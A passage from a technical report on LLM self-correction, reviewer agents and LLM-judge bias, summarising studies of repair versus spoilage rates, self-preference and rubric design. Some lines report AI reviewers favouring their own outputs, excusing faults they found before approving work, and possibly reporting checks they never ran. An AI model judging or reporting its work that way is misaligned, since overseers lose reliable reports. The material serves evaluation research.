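One round then changes accuracy by:

(1 − p)dr − pfb

The first term is the share of all drafts that the round repairs, and the second is the share it spoils. If d = 0.4, r = 0.5, f = 0.1 and b = 0.5, the round repairs 20% of the wrong drafts and spoils 5% of the right ones.

| Right first drafts (p) | Repaired, share of all drafts | Spoiled, share of all drafts | Change in points |
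|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.0% | 2.5% | +7.5 |
| 80% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0 |
| 90% | 2.0% | 4.5% | −2.5 |
| 95% | 1.0% | 4.75% | −3.75 |

Whether a reviewer helps depends on how often the writer's first drafts are already good. Suppose the reviewer flags a fraction d of bad drafts and revision fixes a fraction r of those, but the reviewer also flags a fraction f of good drafts and revision spoils a fraction b of those. The gains and losses are equal when the share of first drafts that are good is p = dr / (dr + fb). Here dr is four times fb, so the break-even point is 80%. The reviewer helps a writer whose share of good drafts is below that and harms one whose share is above it.

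Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same balance from the two overall rates, c for correction (dr in the model above) and γ for corruption (fb). A gain requires:

c > γ × p / (1 − p)

The multiplier p / (1 − p) is 3 when 75% of first drafts are right and 19 when 95% are. At 95%, a revision loop that spoils more than one in 19 right drafts lowers accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one.

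More rounds do not remove this limit. If the rates stayed constant, accuracy in the example would move towards 80% with each round. A starting accuracy of 50% would rise to 57.5% and then 63.1%, while one of 90% would fall to 87.5% and then 85.6%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) gives a formula of this form, in which accuracy converges to a fixed level. In practice the rates may change, since the first round may fix the easiest faults.

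For a long document, the result also depends on whether the draft being judged is the whole document or a single claim. Suppose a report makes 40 claims, of which 38 are true. The report as a whole is faulty, but if the rates above applied to each claim, one round of revision would, on average, correct 0.4 false claims and introduce errors into 1.9 true ones. A reviewer of nearly finished work therefore needs a very low false-alarm rate, which is easier to achieve if it can check the sources.

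### Measured rates of repair and damage

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) studied 29 open-weight models as they reconsidered their answers without outside help. The tasks included yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), school mathematics problems (GSM8K), and questions about whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations (Corr2Cause).

| Model and test | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change in points |
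|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 40.1% | 3.3% | +11.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often, but it still gained 25.5 points because it started with few right answers. Its starting score is suspiciously low compared with that of GPT-3.5, which scored about 76% on the same test in 2023. Part of the gain may therefore reflect a poor first attempt.

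Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Zhang tested five instructions with 11 models on BoolQ. Some urged the models to keep their answers, others urged them to switch, and one was neutral. Average accuracy fell with all five, but least with the neutral one. When urged to switch, the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) found a similar trade-off between keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones.

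One remedy is to revise only some of the answers. Zhang trained small classifiers to predict from the first answer whether revision would help. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ was 80.8% before revision, 72.3% when it revised every answer and 86.0% when the classifier chose which answers to revise. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the whole gain was lost when the classifier chose. Zhang considers these selection results exploratory because some of the records are incomplete. Another remedy, in *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), is to revise several answers and take a vote, which can cancel an isolated harmful change.

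### Self-correction with and without the answer key

The best-known negative results date from 2023. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* showed that GPT-3.5's gains disappeared when the loop lost access to the correct answers. The same thing happened with GPT-4, a much stronger model.

| GPT-4 | First answer | With the answer key | One round without it | Two rounds without it |
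|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| Common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| HotPotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

In the model above, the answer key sets d to 1 and f to 0. Some of the gain requires no insight, because a model told that its multiple-choice answer is wrong can rule out that option.

The sample had 200 mathematics questions, so GPT-4 went from 191 right answers to 183 after one round of revision without the answer key. Reitich calculated from these totals that GPT-4 must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones, depending on how many of its nine wrong answers it corrected.

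None of three differently worded feedback prompts raised GPT-4-Turbo's mathematics score above the 91.5% it got with its first answers. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the mathematics problems, and when it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right one with a wrong one than to correct a mistake.

The same paper tested debate, in which three copies of a ChatGPT model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. It compared this with a majority vote among independent answers. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

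| Answers generated | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate did better than a single answer but worse than a simple vote over the same number of answers. Most of its benefit therefore seems to come from having several attempts. A builder can't just replace a reviewer with a vote when the task is a report, because a report has no single answer to count. But the result is still a reason to compare any loop with an alternative that uses the same amount of computation.

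### Finding a fault and repairing it

A low repair rate can mean that the model misses faults or that it can't fix them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, separated these two causes. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 and marked the first mistake in each. In one, the model was sorting four words alphabetically and dropped "hypochlorite" at the fourth step.

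People without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of five models, located the mistake or correctly reported that there was none in only 52.9% of cases. Asking models to reason about every step also made them more likely to object to flawless solutions, so a more thorough reviewer can raise more false alarms as well as catch more mistakes.

Tyen and colleagues then gave PaLM 2 the true location of the mistake. They removed the faulty step, had the model generate alternatives, and let it continue from one of them. As a control, they repeated the procedure from a random step.

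| Task | Wrong answers repaired: true location | Right answers spoiled: true location | Wrong answers repaired: random location | Right answers spoiled: random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.1% | 11.8% | 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 6.7% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 11.4% | 21.6% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 0% | 10.6% | 8.9% |
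| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 15.9% |

Knowing where the mistake was roughly doubled the repairs on most tasks. Some solutions with right answers also contained a mistake along the way, which triggered a revision that could spoil the answer. Most tasks had only 45 solutions with right answers, so the spoilage rates are rough, but they are high enough to matter. Tyen and colleagues calculate that the repair and spoilage rates for shuffled objects would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower an accuracy of 99% to 92.8%.

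This experiment shows that it helps to know where to try again. It is weaker evidence about written critiques, because PaLM 2 never received an explanation of the mistake. A wrong location may do harm. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026), three older models tried to fix their mathematics errors using their own hints about where the errors were. The hints lowered GPT-3.5's repair rate from 26.8% to 15.5% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29.1% to 12.8%. DeepSeek fixed more errors with the hints, but only 8 of 30 instead of 5.

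Li also suggests that stronger models make deeper errors, such as misreading a problem, which are harder to repair than slips in calculation. If so, d and r would fall as p rises, and a good writer would gain even less than the simple model predicts. The evidence for this is thin. DeepSeek was the most accurate model and repaired the smallest share of its errors without hints, but it repaired 5 out of 30, which is compatible with a wide range of true rates. The models also classified their own errors.

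Later work still suggests that detecting errors is the main obstacle. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, had four models state their confidence after each step of a solution. Confidence stayed between 95.1% and 99.9% even when a model made its first error. The models could often recover when Theron inserted doubt at a mistake, but inserting it at correct steps lowered the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points. A reviewer that questions correct work can therefore make results much worse. Training may help, as *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found for small models that learned to check their own solutions.

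Sometimes a better reviewer would not help, because the reviewer is already right and the writer fails to act on its feedback. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which a tool checks the web links in a model's answer. In the final answers, 0.6% of the links were dead when GPT-5.1 was the writer, compared with 7.5% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, in some cases for up to 14 rounds.

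### RefineBench: improvement with and without guidance

Most of these experiments use short answers. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including essay questions from the California bar exam and humanities questions from Korean universities. Mathematics made up 32% of the problems, the humanities and social sciences 19%, and law 14%.

Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions. Models drafted most of the questions from reference answers and the researchers revised those drafts, while some came from the institutions that set the problems. Experts reviewed a sample of 854 questions and judged 96.1% appropriate. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and an answer passed only if it met every item on the checklist.

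Each model had up to five turns, the first for its initial answer and the rest for revisions. In the unaided condition, the model could refine its answer or stop. In the guided condition, it received the checklist items that its last answer had failed.

| Model | First answer | Unaided, turn 5 | Guided, turn 2 | Guided, turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 76.4% | 94.7% |
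| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 64.8% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 21.8% | 76.9% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 81.7% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 57.6% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 15.9% | 30.1% |

Without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score but gained only 1.8 points, and no model gained more than 2.6. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning became about 70% shorter after the first turn, so it seems to have barely reconsidered its work. With guidance, most of the large models passed the great majority of problems, while the small Llama model failed more than two thirds of them.

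The contrast is less relevant to reviewer agents than it looks, because the guidance came from the same checklist that GPT-4.1 used for grading. The writer therefore learned exactly which marks it had missed, which no ordinary reviewer could tell it. The unaided condition supplied no critique. A reviewer that reads the draft and writes comments falls somewhere between these two conditions, which for Gemini 2.5 Pro means anywhere from 31.3% to 94.7%.

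In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues gave two models the full checklist for revision without telling them which items they had failed. By the fifth turn, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% and Llama-3.1-70B reached 48.2%, compared with 4.6% unaided. For Gemini, the criteria alone account for about 70% of the difference between unaided and guided revision. Some of this effect may be because checklist items drafted from a reference answer can reveal parts of it.

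When the models received only half of the checklist items as feedback, they fixed most of the faults they were told about and few of the others. A writer may therefore treat a critique as a complete list of faults, so any the reviewer misses may go unfixed.

### What the reviewer adds

If most of the gain from a reviewer comes from its criteria, a builder can put them in the writer's first prompt. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* tested this on Self-Refine's task of writing a text using a list of given words, and found that the room for improvement came mostly from an incomplete instruction. With Self-Refine's own prompts, revision raised coverage of the words from 53.0% to 61.1%. When the first prompt clearly told the model to include all the words, the first draft reached 81.8%, and revision lowered that to 75.1%.

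Kamoi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to tools. Some systems search the web only when correcting an answer, although the writer could have searched before writing it. Such a system may produce good final answers, but that doesn't show that reviewing is better than giving the writer the search tool. Running code is different because the program has to be written first. Searching sometimes works better after the first draft too, when the draft's specific claims suggest what to look up.

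A second model helps only if it has useful information to add. In one of Reitich's experiments, Mistral's accuracy on 500 arithmetic problems rose from 34.6% to 85.2% when it was given Llama 3.2's worked solutions. With the roles reversed, Llama's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%, because it corrected 32 wrong answers but spoiled 114 right ones. In another experiment, Llama revised 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when working alone and 100 when also given material from Mistral. The second model supplied its own work in these experiments, not a critique, but a weak reviewer poses a similar danger to a strong writer.

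A capable outside reviewer can help a weak writer. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested Mistral-7B on 12 tasks about social stereotypes and toxic language. On all 12, feedback from a separate DeepSeek model worked better than a plain instruction to avoid bias. On questions about age, for example, accuracy was 58.6% at first, 87.0% with the instruction and 98.8% with the feedback. The right answer to every stereotype question was that the text did not contain enough information, so these drafts were unusually easy to review.

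### Newer reasoning models

Results have changed since 2023, but mainly for tasks with answers that a model can check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tested newer models without outside feedback. One task was SAT, in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that every part of a logical formula holds. Solutions are hard to find but quick to check. The paper also used BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

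| Model | SAT | BBEH, short answers | BBEH, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro improved on SAT even though 97% of its first answers were right, because it changed none of those to wrong ones. When checking is this reliable, revision can help even if most first drafts are good. Its gains on BBEH were small, which fits Anthropic's finding that stronger models need a reviewer less.

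The SAT gains may be somewhat inflated. The revision prompt included an instruction to check every clause one by one, while the first prompt included only a request for an assignment that satisfied them all. The model might have done better on its first attempt with the fuller instruction.

Two other models rated how easy it is to verify answers in each of the 23 BBEH tasks. Tasks rated easier to verify tended to gain more (a correlation of 0.65). Logic puzzles gained 16.2 points on average, while recognising sarcasm lost 3.4 and recommending films lost 4.3. This suggests that a reviewer will help less with style, because judging whether a paragraph is engaging is more like recommending a film than checking a formula.

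Claude Haiku 4.5 also did worse at Codenames, a game in which a player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to several target words. It changed its clue in 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. A loop that rewrites nearly every draft may also be lowering quality, and a builder can measure how often it rewrites without knowing which drafts were good.

None of the BBEH or SAT results involved long-form writing, and Zhang's study left out the leading commercial models. The closest evidence for writing is the law section of RefineBench, where the benefit of revision varied even among strong models working on the same essays. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points without any guidance and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, while GPT-5 refined its answers poorly.

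## Setting up a separate reviewer

A builder who adds a reviewer must decide which model to use, what the reviewer sees, what it checks and when the work is good enough. In March 2026 Rajasekaran, an engineer at Anthropic, published a detailed account of making these choices. One agent, the *generator*, did the work and another, the *evaluator*, criticised it. This report calls them the writer and the reviewer. Rajasekaran took the arrangement from generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other. The two agents produced web pages at first and later whole applications. Page design is a useful comparison for writing because neither has an automatic test of quality.

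The account covers a few runs for which one engineer, Rajasekaran, wrote the criteria, adjusted the reviewer and judged the results. The account is a good guide to how such a system works, but weak evidence of how much each part contributes.

### Anthropic's generator and evaluator

At the start of the project, Claude graded its own work and praised pages that a person would call mediocre. A separate reviewer was lenient too, since it was also a language model judging AI output. But Rajasekaran found it much easier to make the reviewer strict than to make the writer critical of its own work.

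For web pages, the loop ran for 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours. After each critique, the writer had to decide whether to refine the current design or try a different one. In a run that produced a website for a Dutch art museum, the ninth version was a polished landing page with a dark theme. The tenth replaced it with a three-dimensional room where visitors moved between galleries through doorways.

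The reviewer's scores generally rose and then levelled off, but Rajasekaran regularly liked a version from the middle of a run better than the last one. A system that keeps only the final version may therefore throw away a better one.

The application builder added a third agent, a planner, which expanded a short request into a full specification. Rajasekaran asked both the full system and a single agent to build a tool for making retro video games. The single agent's tool looked right, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. The full system produced a playable game, although one wall was too high to jump over. The full system cost more than 20 times as much to run. Review accounts for only part of the difference, because the planner had also asked for a much larger application, with 16 features built in ten stages.

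Those runs used Claude Opus 4.5. With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran dropped the stages and had the reviewer check the finished application. The reviewer had become an unnecessary expense for tasks that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, but it still helped with harder parts. In a music production program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the reviewer found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button did not record.

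### Do models favour their own text?

The simplest reviewer is another copy of the writer's model. The main objection is *self-preference*, a model's tendency to rate its own output higher than it deserves.

Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's own answer may be the better one. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers and found that much of strong models' preference for their own answers was justified. Harmful self-preference, where a judge chose its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on questions the judge was bad at answering.

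Even that may not be favouritism, since a judge that can't solve a problem may be guessing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge is just as likely to choose the replacement, it has no preference for its own answers. Only about half of the earlier findings the paper re-examined remained statistically significant.

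Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers that two other models had scored as nearly equal. They defined the bias as:

β = ρ − ρ₀

ρ is how often a judge chooses its own answer over an equally good one, and ρ₀ is how often it chooses a given answer when neither is its own. A choice counts only if the judge makes it with the answers shown in both orders. The table shows four of the 20 judges.

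| Judge | Own answer chosen (ρ) | Baseline (ρ₀) | Bias in points (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. A builder therefore can't assume that a model will overrate its own answers, or that a stronger model will be less biased.

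A reviewer in a loop usually checks one draft against criteria instead of choosing between two. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that checking against criteria reduces a model's bias toward its own output but does not remove it. They used criteria that a program could verify, such as "no commas". When an output failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written it. GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to do so when judging code, but it judged 97% of the code criteria correctly overall, so that ratio probably compares two small error rates.

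Results from later models are similar. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly more lenient towards responses from their own model family. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found that five of six judges favored their own outputs, but found no significant preference for outputs from the judge's model family.

The reason may be familiarity. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models, and no judge scored its own answers. Each family still received 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from its own judge than from the others. The judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and adjusting for this predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

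A reviewer's score can also change when it knows who wrote the draft. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story constraints, which carry no writing style. When judging blind, the models did not favour the sets they had selected themselves. Labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score, even when the label was false. A reviewer's prompt should therefore not include the author's identity.

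Self-preference could also make a writer resist good corrections. Guey and Bougault (2026) offered models fixes that a program had confirmed were correct, in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*. Models rejected 15.3% of the fixes to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20.4% of the same fixes, a difference that could be due to chance. But the models were mid-tier and the fixes were simple, such as adding a required word, so the result may not apply to a disputed argument.

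A reviewer from a different model family may still share the writer's preference for AI-written text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between product descriptions by people and by AI. All five preferred GPT-4's descriptions to the human ones, choosing them 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose GPT-4's only 36% of the time. Across products, films and research abstracts, the models' extra preference for their own text was 1.9 points and could be zero. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin runs a company with a commercial interest in the question. If current models share this taste, a reviewer from any family may approve prose that human readers dislike.

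### Does a reviewer from another family help?

Song tested whether a different model finds different faults, using 30 documents and programs by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. One review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, finding 76 of 145 errors compared with the pair's 82, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from combining different models.

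On technical tutorials, every reviewer from another developer did better than every form of review by Claude, while on code Claude did slightly better than the others. The tutorials were in Korean, but many of Claude's reviews were in English, so the scoring program, which searched for Korean keywords, may have scored them too low.

A reviewer from another model family also makes its own mistakes. About 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms seemed to come from gaps in their knowledge, mostly claims that a feature or tool did not exist. A reviewer with older training data could likewise reject a recent fact in a report, unless it can look the fact up.

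In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) changed only the reviewer. The writer, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and each reviewer saw the same answers.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Repaired | Spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| Same model | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 9 | 3 | 58% |
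| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

The writer's own model was too harsh as a reviewer here, which is the opposite of self-preference. It rejected 18 correct answers. The writer kept 15 of them and changed the other three, all of which became wrong. The harshness therefore did little damage, but a writer that followed instructions more faithfully would have done worse.

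The six-point difference between the same model and gpt-oss-20b could be chance. 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable and counted as approvals, which may have reduced its false alarms. The weak Llama model doubled the cost and changed nothing.

A reviewer's ability seems to matter more than whether it is a different model from the writer. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of two strong models on 116 programming problems.

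| Writer | Alone | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed 3 that had failed and broke 13 that worked. Someone with access to both models would have done best to let Claude write alone. GPT-5.5 wrote the final program itself, so it could replace good code with its own, whereas a reviewer that only comments leaves that decision to the writer.

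These results favour choosing a reviewer that is good at the task, and using a model from another family only if it is good enough. The writer's own model is a reasonable choice when it is the most capable one available. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) adds that the best auditor from another family depends on the bias it has to catch, so there may be no single best reviewer.

### Fresh or shared context

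A reviewer can see only the draft, the draft and the request, or the whole conversation that led to the draft. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) compared all three. Song's later analysis of the data found no significant gain from reviewing in a new session instead of the original one.

A reviewer that sees only the draft can't tell whether the draft answers the question. Giving the reviewer the whole conversation lets it see why the writer made a choice, such as leaving out a topic at the user's request, but also exposes it to the writer's reasoning.

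*CoWriter* takes the middle course, which suits most writing. Its reviewer sees the writing goal but not the chat, and it can retrieve source material to check a claim. If an earlier decision matters, the builder can add it to the goal.

### Criteria and the meaning of "done"

Rajasekaran replaced the question of whether a design was beautiful, which Claude could not answer consistently, with four criteria.

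| Criterion | What the reviewer looked for | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Design quality | Colours, type, layout and images that form a coherent whole | Higher |
| Originality | Deliberate choices instead of templates and default styles | Higher |
| Craft | Sound spacing, contrast and text hierarchy | Lower |
| Functionality | Users can find the main actions and complete tasks | Lower |

Craft and functionality had less weight because Claude already did well on them. The originality criterion penalised signs of generic AI design, such as purple gradients over white cards. By the same reasoning, a reviewer in a writing loop would give less weight to grammar and more to the argument, the evidence or whatever the writer usually gets wrong.

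The writer also received the criteria. Its first pages were better than pages made without the criteria, even before the reviewer commented. This agrees with the earlier finding that clear instructions can account for much of a loop's apparent gain. But the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" in the criteria also made the pages look more alike, so a few words of praise in a rubric can reduce variety.

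Separate criteria may also make a reviewer fairer. Yang and colleagues had biased judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then chose the answer that won on most criteria. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. In medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on communication than on accuracy, and more on criteria that penalise a fault than on those that reward a strength. The criterion "every figure has a source" may therefore be safer than "the report contains unsupported figures".

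For applications, the two agents agreed on what "done" meant before coding began. The writer proposed what to build in the next stage and how to verify it, and the reviewer requested changes until both accepted the plan. The plan for one stage, which included the game maker's level editor, had 27 criteria. Criteria this detailed made the reviewer's complaints specific enough for the writer to act on without further investigation.

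An agreement for a report could list the questions the report must answer and the kind of source each answer needs. The reviewer can easily miss a fault that the agreement doesn't cover. A builder can reduce this risk by also asking the reviewer for the most serious problem outside the list.

### Examples of scored work

A criterion doesn't specify how good is good enough, so Rajasekaran gave the reviewer example designs with detailed score breakdowns. The examples brought the reviewer's judgements closer to Rajasekaran's own and reduced the drift in scores from one round to the next.

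Examples are most useful for qualities that are hard to define, such as originality. But they reflect the taste of whoever scored them, and a set of similar examples could teach the reviewer to reward one style. It would make sense to include good work of different kinds and at least one polished but weak piece.

The examples came from the design experiment, but the reviewer of the applications needed a different correction. In early runs, it found real faults but decided they were not serious and approved the work. It also tested only the obvious features. Rajasekaran looked through the reviewer's logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and revised its instructions to correct them. After several rounds of this, it graded reasonably, though it still missed small layout problems and faults in less accessible features.

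Reading the logs matters because an approval looks the same whether the reviewer found nothing or found a fault and excused it. One remedy is to have the reviewer list every fault before giving a verdict, and to use a fixed rule to determine which faults block approval.

### Tools and sources

The reviewer of the web pages used Playwright, a program that controls a web browser, to move around the live page and take screenshots, rather than judging from the code or a single picture. In the applications, it clicked through features as a user would and checked the database. The broken game shows why this was worthwhile. Its characters appeared on screen, and the fault became apparent only when someone tried to play.

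*CRITIC* (2023) is the early example of critique grounded in tools. It came out in the same year as Self-Refine and uses a similar loop, but the model checks its draft with external tools before criticising it. In the notation used earlier, the critique becomes:

cₜ = R(x, yₜ, eₜ)

The new term, eₜ, is the evidence the tools return. The model gathers new evidence after each revision, and the loop ends when the critique indicates that the answer is correct or after a fixed number of rounds.

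CRITIC's tools can include a search engine, a calculator or a program that runs code. The model needs no special training, because examples in the prompt show it how to use the tools. CRITIC does not need a second model either, because the tools supply the outside information.

Tools help less with judgements of taste. In the music program, Claude could test the buttons but could not hear the music, so its feedback on the sound was less useful.

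Tools also take time. A reviewer can report a check it did not make, so it should return the evidence with each finding, such as the source sentence that contradicts the draft.

### The pass mark

The reviewer of the applications had a minimum score for each of four criteria: product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. A stage that fell below any minimum failed, and the writer received detailed feedback. An average score would have let an attractive design make up for a broken feature, and in a report it could let fluent prose make up for an invented source.

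An average is still reasonable for qualities that can compensate for each other, such as vivid style and brevity. A loop can require every factual check to pass and average the style scores.

When a draft must pass every criterion, a longer list makes a reviewer more likely to reject good work. Suppose a reviewer checks 27 criteria and wrongly fails a faultless draft on each one 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the draft passes all 27 with probability 0.99²⁷, or about 76%. Nearly a quarter of faultless drafts would go back for revision, which might make them worse. It is safer to fail drafts automatically only for serious faults and report the rest as suggestions.

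A score such as 7 out of 10 also means little unless you know which reviewer gave it. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three AI agents reviewed 117 AI-written papers. Codex gave every agent's papers their lowest scores and Kimi Code gave them their highest, with a difference of 2.8 points between the two reviewers' averages. The differences between reviewers were larger than any tendency of the agents to favour their own papers. A builder who changes the reviewer's model therefore has to set the pass mark again, using drafts of known quality.

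### Several reviewers

Two reviewers can find more errors than one if they miss different ones. In Song's mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, for a total of 85. If each model's chance of catching an error had been independent of the other's, they would have found about 96. The models tended to catch and miss the same errors, so a second reviewer added less than its individual score suggests.

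A builder also has to decide how to combine the reviews. Passing on every complaint catches more faults but also includes every false alarm. Passing on only the complaints that most reviewers share removes many false alarms but also drops any fault that only one reviewer noticed. For a report, requiring a majority works better for matters of taste, while one reviewer with a contradicting source should be enough to flag a factual error.

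Panels reduce the bias of individual judges but don't remove it. Pombal and colleagues combined judges from five model families by majority vote, which reduced self-preference and matched or improved accuracy. The quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of families. Awuni and colleagues found that the make-up of a panel changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel that represented all four model families equally.

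Writer agents can also review each other. *LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for fiction meant to keep the drafts from becoming alike. Three agents with different roles, such as a humanistic writer and an ecological writer, each draft a science fiction story of about 300 words. They comment on each other's first drafts, and then each agent revises its own story without seeing the others' revisions. The experiment used 100 story prompts and three rounds.

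They compared this with a single unrevised story and three other methods. In the *teacher* method, one agent advises the writers. In *debate*, agents challenge each other's drafts, and in *discussion*, they read each other's drafts and update their own.

Two measures of originality compared the stories with 1,003 classic science fiction novels. One was the difference in vocabulary:

D = Σ p(w) log(p(w) / q(w))

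Here p(w) is how often a word appears in the story, and q(w) is how often it appears in the novels. The other measure was the distance in meaning from the most similar passage, calculated as one minus the highest similarity. GPT-4o also scored five aspects of each story from 0 to 5, and the table gives the average of these scores. The writer was Llama 3.2 3B, a small model.

| Method | Average quality score | Vocabulary difference | Distance from nearest passage |
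|---|---|---|---|
| Single story | 3.54 | 2.233 | 0.345 |
| Teacher | 3.64 | 2.356 | 0.393 |
| Debate | 3.74 | 2.501 | 0.424 |
| Discussion | 3.84 | 2.597 | 0.435 |
| LLM Review | 4.00 | 2.638 | 0.441 |

LLM Review came first on all three measures, but the discussion method produced stories that were almost as original, even though its writers saw each other's work. The results therefore only weakly support the idea that hiding revisions protects originality. The measures also reward strangeness, so a story of random words could score well.

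Nine students rated the LLM Review stories at around 4, close to the scores GPT-4o gave them. The students did not rate stories from the other methods, so their ratings don't show whether people would prefer the reviewed ones. The method cost about nine times as much as generating a single story. Scores were generally best with three rounds and three agents. Adding more agents lowered every score, perhaps because each comment then had less influence.

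### Debate and simpler methods

In the 2023 experiments with ChatGPT, debate did worse than a majority vote over the same number of answers. Recent work gives debate hardly any more support.

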